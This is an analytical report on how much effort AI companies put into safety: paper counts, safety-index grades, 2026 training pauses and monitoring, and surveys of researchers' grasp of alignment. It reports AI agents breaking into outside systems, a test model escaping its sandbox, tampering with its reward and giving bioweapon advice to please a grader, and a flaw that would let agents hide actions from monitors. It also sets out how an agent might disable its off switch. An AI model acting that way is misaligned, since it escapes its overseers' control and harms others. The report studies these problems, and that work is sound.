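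Classifying work by its title adds further error, because a paper counts as safety research only if the model gives it more than a 50% chance of being about safety. Ten papers at 40% each would add nothing to the count, although about four of them would be about safety if the model's estimates were accurate.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts papers more carefully. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its list builds on a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, and covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse:

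| Safety papers published | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to the end of May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or the French company Mistral.

Anthropic's output of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, even though its share in the study of titles fell. Google DeepMind published fewer safety papers each year, while its share in that study rose slightly. Both pairs of trends could be real, since one is an amount and the other a share. But the two sources also counted different things, and with so few papers a year, one team could change the trend by splitting a project into three papers.

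Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published 22 of these papers in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. They published 20 in the first five months of 2026, a rate of 48 a year. The companies' total compute grew much faster than their number of papers. That doesn't prove that safety work fell behind, since a single experiment on a frontier model now costs far more than it did in 2023.

### Safety papers that measure capability

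Some papers count as safety research even though the progress they report is mostly in capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks largely track a model's general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

A developer might train a larger model on more text and see its score rise from 60% to 75% on a quiz that tests whether models repeat common myths. The score rose because the larger model knows more facts, not because it is more honest. It might still lie about whether it had finished a task, but a paper about the new score could easily have "truthfulness" in its title.

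The effect on paper counts could be large. Suppose a company publishes 40 papers and presents 20 of them as safety research. If eight of those 20 only report scores that rose because the model became more capable, excluding them lowers safety's share from 50% to 30%. A classifier given only titles can't correct for this. The Future of Life Institute's list should be less affected, because it excludes papers focused on capabilities or about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

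A benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful, because users are safer if more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes. But that improvement would have come without extra safety work, so it isn't evidence that the company put effort into safety. It is also unlikely to help with problems that capability makes worse, such as models noticing when they are being tested.

Researchers can test whether a method improves safety by comparing models of similar capability. If two models do equally well at maths, coding and general knowledge, and the one trained with the new method deceives its users half as often, the method probably caused the difference. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution when they excluded methods that made a model significantly worse at general tasks, although this doesn't rule out gains in capability.

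### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

Counting papers is a small part of the institute's index, which grades nine companies on their safety practices. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six categories, from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the categories they knew best. The institute averaged those grades for each category, and averaged the six categories for an overall score:

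| Company | Overall grade | Overall score, out of 4.3 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Existential safety, the weakest category, is the closest to alignment and control. It covers a company's strategy for keeping very capable systems safe, its monitoring of models used inside the company, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. A grade of D means the company's plans are vague or incomplete, and an F means it has no credible strategy.

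Anthropic got only a D+ even though it had published 46 safety papers. The institute found no explicit strategy from Anthropic or OpenAI for making sure that they can align or control AGI, and no numerical limit on the risk of failure that either company would accept. OpenAI, however, said in the survey that it had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial, and referred to *How we think about safety and alignment*. Z.ai said that it had an internal plan but hadn't published it because the field was changing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain.

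The overall grade is a poor guide to alignment and control because existential safety is only a sixth of it. A company with an F for existential safety and a B in everything else would score 2.5, enough for the C+ that Anthropic received. The other categories include privacy, watermarks and protection for whistleblowers, which matter for other reasons. One of these categories also uses scores on several safety benchmarks, so companies could get a higher grade partly because their models are more capable.

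A few opinions can also change a grade. If one of five reviewers grading a category changed a C to an F, the average would drop by 0.4 points, at least the gap between a C and a C-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed.

Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share its concerns. A panel that expected alignment to be easy would probably have given higher grades. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades, since reviewers who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree that Anthropic has published more about its safeguards than DeepSeek has.

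Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Its customers can run the models themselves and add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral came last, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release weights and both scored more than twice as high. It also doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework for identifying and managing serious risks.

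The index relies mostly on public information, so it can't always distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that keeps its work private. The survey was meant to help with this, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral didn't complete it. For example, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although Glass.ai included the company in its count of 373 safety staff. The reviewers had no evidence from after 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face that July or the companies' responses to it.

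## How companies moved effort after the incidents of 2026

Counts of staff, papers and compute mostly show effort at a single point in time, but in 2026 outsiders could see how companies responded when their own systems misbehaved. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case in August.

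Both companies stopped some work and tightened their safeguards, so effort responds to events. The episode doesn't show whether safety's share of effort rises steadily with capability, because either company appears to have published only one such figure. That figure is Anthropic's 6%, for a week that ended on 20 July, just as OpenAI began to restrict its training.

### What the companies stopped

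Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Models practise in "environments", which are simulated workplaces or puzzles with a way of scoring the result.

| What the company stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its RL environments | About a month from April | Faulty environments |
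| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The attack, and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Less than five weeks | Its own incidents |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Its own incidents |
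| OpenAI: RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | An agent that reached the internet |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in September | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic: first stage of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Higher safety standards |

OpenAI slowed down in August because of the attack and because it had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the attack, might have "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already set stricter requirements for models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

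GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear case of a company putting safety first. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI dropped the release because, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision normal business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. By November, OpenAI was citing it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, but a company that cared only about sales might also withhold an agent that lies to its customers. The training pauses are better evidence of concern for safety because they didn't improve any product in the short run.

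### Where the compute went

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had "shifted resources towards safety". That phrase can cover leaving capability compute idle, adding security and monitoring, and doing more alignment research, but only the last directly raises alignment's share of the work.

Short training pauses hardly change safety's share of the research compute a company uses in a year. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if the invented laboratory stopped all its capability research for that long and continued safety research as usual, safety's share for the year would rise only from 9.1% to 9.7%. Pauses can also interrupt alignment research, which often needs the newest models. In August, many of OpenAI's training and evaluation jobs for Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and the company moved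 safety and alignment jobs first.

Compute that a company withdraws from one model may also move to its other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August, RL compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that for every 100 units of RL compute before the restriction, Astra-class models went from about 25 to 10 and other models from about 75 to 87, so the total fell by only about 2%.

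OpenAI says researchers found other uses for the chips they could no longer use on Astra, but it doesn't say how much of that compute went to alignment. So restricting one model can make that model safer to develop without slowing the company's overall research much. The July shutdown had a larger effect, with RL compute dropping sharply. Until 6 August, most of what Astra-class models still used went to testing safety and security improvements.

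Monitoring probably changed the share of development effort that goes to safety more than the pauses did. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It runs the most compute-intensive checks only on activity that looks suspicious, as Anthropic's two-stage classifiers do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra compute at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, though this varies a lot between jobs.

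If the invented laboratory used 200 of its 500 capability units to run models under such monitoring, the monitors would use another 40 units. Taking those 40 from other capability research would raise safety's share of research compute from 9% to 16%. All of the increase would go to control, with no additional alignment experiments. Unlike a pause, the increase would last as long as the company kept the monitors on.

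More compute for monitoring doesn't guarantee that the monitoring works. Redwood Research and METR, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

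OpenAI also said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost". The compute used to investigate the attack was probably a small part of that cost. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it likely cost between $4 million and $15 million, less than 0.05% of OpenAI's 2025 spending. Engineers' time and research delays probably cost much more, but a safety share measured in compute would not include them.

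### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more people than Glass.ai counted on Anthropic's entire safety staff in March. The move was not a response to the July incidents, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported it alongside the summer's pauses.

Anthropic's engineers began moving to security work in early April. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using far more autonomous agents than existing monitoring could handle. Some researchers also left capability training to work on safeguards and security, and product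 teams stopped developing most new features.

The reassignment was temporary, but each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer, before the incidents became public. Much of the work was ordinary security, such as reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights. Some of it also served as control, such as blocking outgoing internet traffic, which makes it harder for a thief to copy a model and for an agent to reach systems outside the company. The work did not bring the models' goals closer to what Anthropic intended.

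In early 2026, Anthropic's staff were creating RL environments faster than they could check them, and some environments rewarded models for cheating. In February the company undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of this. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated those only after fixing them.

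To test the effects of these faults, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sealed test environment and attack other systems, tampered with its own reward, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the simulations of cyber incidents. The experiment is good evidence that cleaning up training environments prevents some serious misalignment, although Anthropic doesn't believe cheating in training is the only cause.

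Anthropic's reported 6% excludes work that also makes training more effective, such as repairing a broken RL environment. Anthropic could therefore have done a lot more for alignment in April without raising its reported share.

### What lasted into the winter

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some agents escaped their test environments and reached the internet, so OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and tightened its network restrictions, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

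On 29 September, OpenAI also published guidelines on what it should show before training a model. They are based on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For RL, developers would argue that training discourages misaligned behaviour, that the model can't escape, and that monitors would catch it if it tried. For example, developers should remove opportunities to cheat from the training data and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

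The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star", because it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only RL, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI had said that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. The guidelines should make alignment work harder to skip, because a developer needs evidence of alignment to complete a safety case. But a company can meet the same standard of evidence with very different amounts of work, so the guidelines don't set the share of effort that goes to safety.

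Anthropic made its largest known move towards alignment in November, without a new incident prompting it. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that trained and ran its models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, and delaying the next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic hasn't said how many of these people will work on alignment, but even a quarter of the 100 would be a large addition to the 119 safety staff outsiders had found there.

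Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay shows much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, mainly to protect the model from theft. Meanwhile, it released two new models on 9 November. *Same Song, New Ticker* still believes that Anthropic moved some effort, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That seems right, but the emphasis on theft is a reason not to count the whole delay as time for alignment.

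Anthropic is also trying out a rule that affects alignment research more directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead, which gives safety researchers a two-week head start. As with any share of effort going to safety, the weakness is that the company decides which projects count as safety.

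The moves in April and November, and OpenAI's extra restrictions on Astra, were at least partly a response to growing capability rather than to an accident. They are the best evidence from 2026 that companies put more effort into safety as their models become more capable. But the April reassignment had largely ended within a few months, so effort may rise in bursts and fall back between them.

### Moves in the other direction

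In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race models described earlier, in which a careful company can lose to a careless rival.

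Anthropic still slowed some of its work several times after dropping the pledge, but its caution became harder to predict. In August it argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of the month it had disclosed pausing some training environments for several weeks. The two statements may be consistent, since Anthropic never stopped training altogether, but outsiders had no rule for judging when it should do so.

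The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had begun the year by moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, under competition from Google and Anthropic. The shift shows how quickly competition can change what a company works on. It doesn't show that OpenAI cut alignment, because long-term research isn't necessarily safety research.

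Competition also puts pressure on testing time. In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons unless it had the right safeguards. The model was days from release, and Anthropic was hurrying to keep up with competitors, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic has since disclosed that the model tended to cheat during training and that the company didn't notice until late in training.

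OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It had to decide without knowing whether other developers were meeting comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI now wants common standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind. It has an obvious interest in slowing its rivals too, but its complaint is plausible because Anthropic had not yet disclosed any pause in training when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August.

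## What surveys show about researchers' knowledge of safety problems

Surveys and interviews give more direct evidence of what researchers know than companies' responses to the incidents of 2026, which are a poor guide to it. However, most cover what researchers worry about or want, and the survey that tested several alignment concepts by name had only 111 respondents.

### Which concepts researchers recognise

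For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts during a research fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the same fellowship. Anyone with one accepted paper or a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning qualified, so some of the experts were early in their careers.

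About 10% of the people asked to take the survey responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% (at most 18 people) worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers.

Respondents rated how well they knew four safety concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The middle column here is what remains after subtracting the two figures that Field gives:

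| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The idea is specialised, and a researcher can do good alignment work without it.

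The paper's abstract overstates one result by reporting that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. The remaining 63% included some people who had only heard of it, whom Field grouped with those who never had. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure may be a good deal higher.

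### Does it matter if they don't know the terms?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same means. Suppose an agent has to keep a warehouse stocked, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it has filled the month's orders. Disabling the switch would remove that risk. Agents told to cure a disease or to win an election would also do better if nobody could switch them off, so all three have a reason to avoid being switched off, although nobody gave them a wish to survive. Extra money and computer access would also help with all three goals.

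The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead to achieve a goal, understands that people can switch it off, and puts the goal above obeying them. A chatbot that answers one question and stops doesn't fit that description well, and developers can try to train agents to accept being switched off. Researchers who know all this can reasonably doubt that the hypothesis describes real systems. The gap in knowledge matters for those who trust the off switch because they think nobody would program an AI with a survival instinct, since they haven't understood the argument.

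One method of scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't judge unaided) uses a second model to check the first. If the first writes 10,000 lines of code, the second flags the 12 it rates most suspicious, and a person checks those. This works only if confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, and if the second model doesn't hide the first one's flaws. Many engineers already use one model to review another's code, so they know the basic idea even if they don't know the term. They may not have thought about what to do when the two models disagree and no person can tell which is right.

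Asking experts whether they know a term can understate what they know. When Field asked about machine learning, 43% of the experts were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Almost everyone who trains models does this, so many of those experts must have known the practice but not its name.

About 51% of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the instrumental convergence hypothesis predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", so at least about 14% of the experts accepted the prediction without knowing the term.

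### Tools or agents

Field also asked how far people agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers to five of them formed two clusters:

| Statement | Experts who agreed | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | Controllable tool |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | Controllable tool |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Controllable tool |
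| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | Uncontrollable agent |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Uncontrollable agent |

(The abstract gives 78% for the last statement.) People who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others. People who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to want AGI sooner and to know fewer of the safety concepts.

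Many experts don't fit neatly into either cluster. For example, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger that engineers should still work on. Wide support for taking the problem seriously therefore doesn't show that experts agree on how serious it is.

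### Are researchers less worried because they know less?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His evidence is that the experts who knew least were also the least concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

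Researchers more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.23). Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation).

Safety researchers may explain part of the link. They know the terms from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried. About 25 of Field's experts knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and about four of those agreed with the statement about turning AIs off. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none of the eight agreed, which would fit that group's very low average score on the statement, then four of the other 17 (24%) agreed. With only 17 people, the gap between 24% and 41% could easily be due to chance.

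Concern can also lead to knowledge. People who start to worry about AI will probably read about it and learn the vocabulary, while people who think AGI is a century away have little reason to.

In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but by too little to rule out chance, and he found no significant difference between the texts. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, the passage on alignment should have had some effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

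### What researchers say when they hear the arguments

In an interview, researchers can respond to an idea even if they don't know its name. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. Of those interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment.

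Gates then described the alignment problem in ordinary words. In one example, people tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to express such wishes in a form that a system can optimise. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called that argument valid, 30 of whom hadn't heard of AI alignment before. Those who knew the term were only slightly more likely to accept the argument.

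Many people who rejected the argument gave reasons. Some expected ordinary AI development to solve alignment, and others expected testing to catch problems before release. Researchers also disagreed about whether an AI would have an incentive to protect itself. Those who doubted it mostly said that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that created such an incentive, or that people or other AIs would be monitoring it. These replies may be wrong, but they are disagreements about how hard the problem is, and some resemble Leike's argument for improving safeguards step by step.

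When Gates followed up five to six months later, about half of the participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. A conversation may change more minds than five minutes of reading, although some participants may have answered to please the interviewer. The results are also rough, because Gates didn't ask everyone every question and one helper labelled most of the answers without a systematic check.

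Knowledge of alignment has probably spread since those interviews. About 70% of the academics in Field's survey knew at least a little about the alignment problem, while only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it. ChatGPT came out between the two studies. But Field's respondents rated their own knowledge, and people who recognised the subject may have been more willing to answer his email.

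### Support for more safety research

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 524 AI researchers by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues in autumn 2019, found that 68% wanted the field to prioritise AI safety more than it did. In a similar survey in 2016, the figure was 49%. The wording may explain some of the increase, because the 2019 survey used a new definition of safety that included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", which many people who never think about alignment would support. In the 2019 survey, 3% said they weren't familiar with AI safety at all, and 15% said they were very familiar with it.

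The research group AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey three times. The questions have stayed almost the same, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In 2023, about 70% of respondents wanted safety research to get more priority, DailyAI reports, and 72% did in the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024.

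Researchers' support for more safety research doesn't show how large a share they think it should have. Someone who would raise that share from 5% to 6% of research compute can give the same answer as someone who would raise it to 50%. Their support also doesn't show whether they would give up any capability research in return, or whether they understand the safety problems, since people can want more cancer research without understanding tumours.

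AI Impacts also asks about the alignment problem itself, after setting out an argument for it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. A majority of those who got the question considered alignment harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on than those problems at the time. So most researchers don't dismiss alignment as easy, though a researcher can consider it harder than translation or image recognition and still expect ordinary engineering to solve all three.

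### Why surveys disagree about the danger

In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%. A year earlier the median was 5%. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

A survey by researchers at University College London in June and July 2024 gave a very different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were all more common answers. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology".

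These results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. The December survey also asked about particular dangers over the next 30 years. 46% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, and 83% had that level of concern about the spread of false information. They ranked the dangers much as the London researchers' respondents did, but far more of them expressed concern about misaligned AI when the survey listed it as an option.

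O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they could predict it and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to this framing. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how sound the method is because of misunderstandings.

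Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. In December 2024, respondents expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. If a change of wording can move an answer by 56 years, a median of 10% for something nobody has observed shouldn't carry much weight. But open questions also distort the results, because they record only the worry that comes to mind first. The roughly 97% who named something other than existential risk didn't necessarily think that risk was negligible.

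Neither survey tested whether people understand alignment. A researcher could give a high or low probability of catastrophe whether they had studied the problem for years or not at all.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. Field's finding that 21% knew instrumental convergence well comes from about a tenth of the people he contacted. If none of the others knew it well, the figure for everyone he emailed would be 2%, and if all of them did, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the answers alone where the true figure lies between them. People who care about AI safety were probably more likely to answer, in which case Field's figures overstate how well researchers know the concepts.

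Larger surveys have the same weakness. The London researchers invited 99,516 people and analysed answers from about 4% of them. AI Impacts got replies from 10% of the 19,874 addresses it used in 2024, and kept 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. It found that most groups of researchers responded to its 2023 survey at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can look up how interested the people who didn't answer are in alignment.

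The claim that capability researchers don't understand the problem usually refers to the people who build the most powerful models, and the surveys reached few of them. AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers at six leading conferences and journals. Frontier companies publish less and less there, so AI Impacts' researchers think those companies' staff are probably underrepresented. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Field had at most 18 respondents from industry, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

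Interviews with people at leading companies also have selection problems. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Field has also interviewed 25 AI researchers about AI that improves itself. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), he writes that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than about automating any other. This suggests that at least some of them have thought about where the technology could lead.

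### Answers from before and after the attacks

Nearly all of this evidence predates the incidents of 2026. Respondents to the London survey hadn't even seen reasoning models, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out. Researchers who doubted then that an AI would ever attack another company's computers have since seen several do it. Some will have changed their minds, and others will have learned the concepts from news coverage.

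The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% preferred slower progress. The difference is large enough to suggest that opinion has shifted, but the surveys used different questions and samples.

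Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of the Cybernews respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. But malicious use (37.9%) and economic and political effects (28.2%) both ranked ahead of misalignment as the main danger of the next ten years. The incidents may have made researchers more cautious without making alignment their main worry.

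### A survey that could settle the question

For a better survey, leading companies could give an independent polling organisation a list of everyone who does capability research, and the organisation could draw names at random and promise anonymity. About 385 answers would reduce the margin of error to five percentage points. The response rate matters more than the number of answers, though, so the companies should let people answer during working hours. If 80% of those invited responded and 21% of respondents knew a concept, the true share among everyone invited would be between 17% and 37%, compared with between 2% and 92% if about 10% responded.

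The questions should test whether respondents understand the ideas before asking whether they know the terms. Respondents could read a description of the warehouse agent that doesn't use the term "instrumental convergence", then explain why the agent might resist being switched off and what could prevent that. Pollsters could then ask which terms on a list respondents know, and include one they had made up. If 10% of people claimed to know it, readers would know to discount the other familiarity figures.

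To separate knowledge from agreement, the pollsters could ask each respondent for the strongest argument that alignment will need more than ordinary engineering, and the strongest argument that it won't. Graders who didn't know the respondents' jobs would score both answers. Researchers who argued both sides well would show that they understood the debate, whichever side they took. Safety researchers should take the same test, since they may be just as bad at explaining why their critics disagree.

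Testing whether researchers underestimate the problem is harder, but forecasts would help. Before a company or institute publishes its tests of a new model, respondents could predict the results. In AISI's simulation, for example, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. If capability researchers had typically predicted 1% and safety researchers 10%, that would be evidence that capability researchers underestimate how often current models misbehave. Showing a pattern would take many such forecasts, and they would be weaker evidence about systems far more capable than today's.

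Finally, the pollsters could offer a day's course on alignment to a random half of the respondents and survey everyone again six months later. If concern rose only among those who took the course, lack of knowledge would partly explain low concern. If they learned the arguments but kept their old views, disagreement about the evidence would be a more likely explanation, and further teaching would do little to change their minds.

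## What insiders and sceptics say about how well the problem is understood

The surveys reached few of the people who build the most powerful models, but some of those people have spoken publicly about what they and their colleagues understand. Their best-known critics say they underestimate how hard alignment is, but don't usually accuse them of never having heard of it. Several insiders say nobody yet knows how to align systems much smarter than people.

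### What developers admit they can't do

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it wrote that it had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligent AI, meaning one much smarter than people. It expected training from human feedback to fail once people could no longer supervise models reliably.

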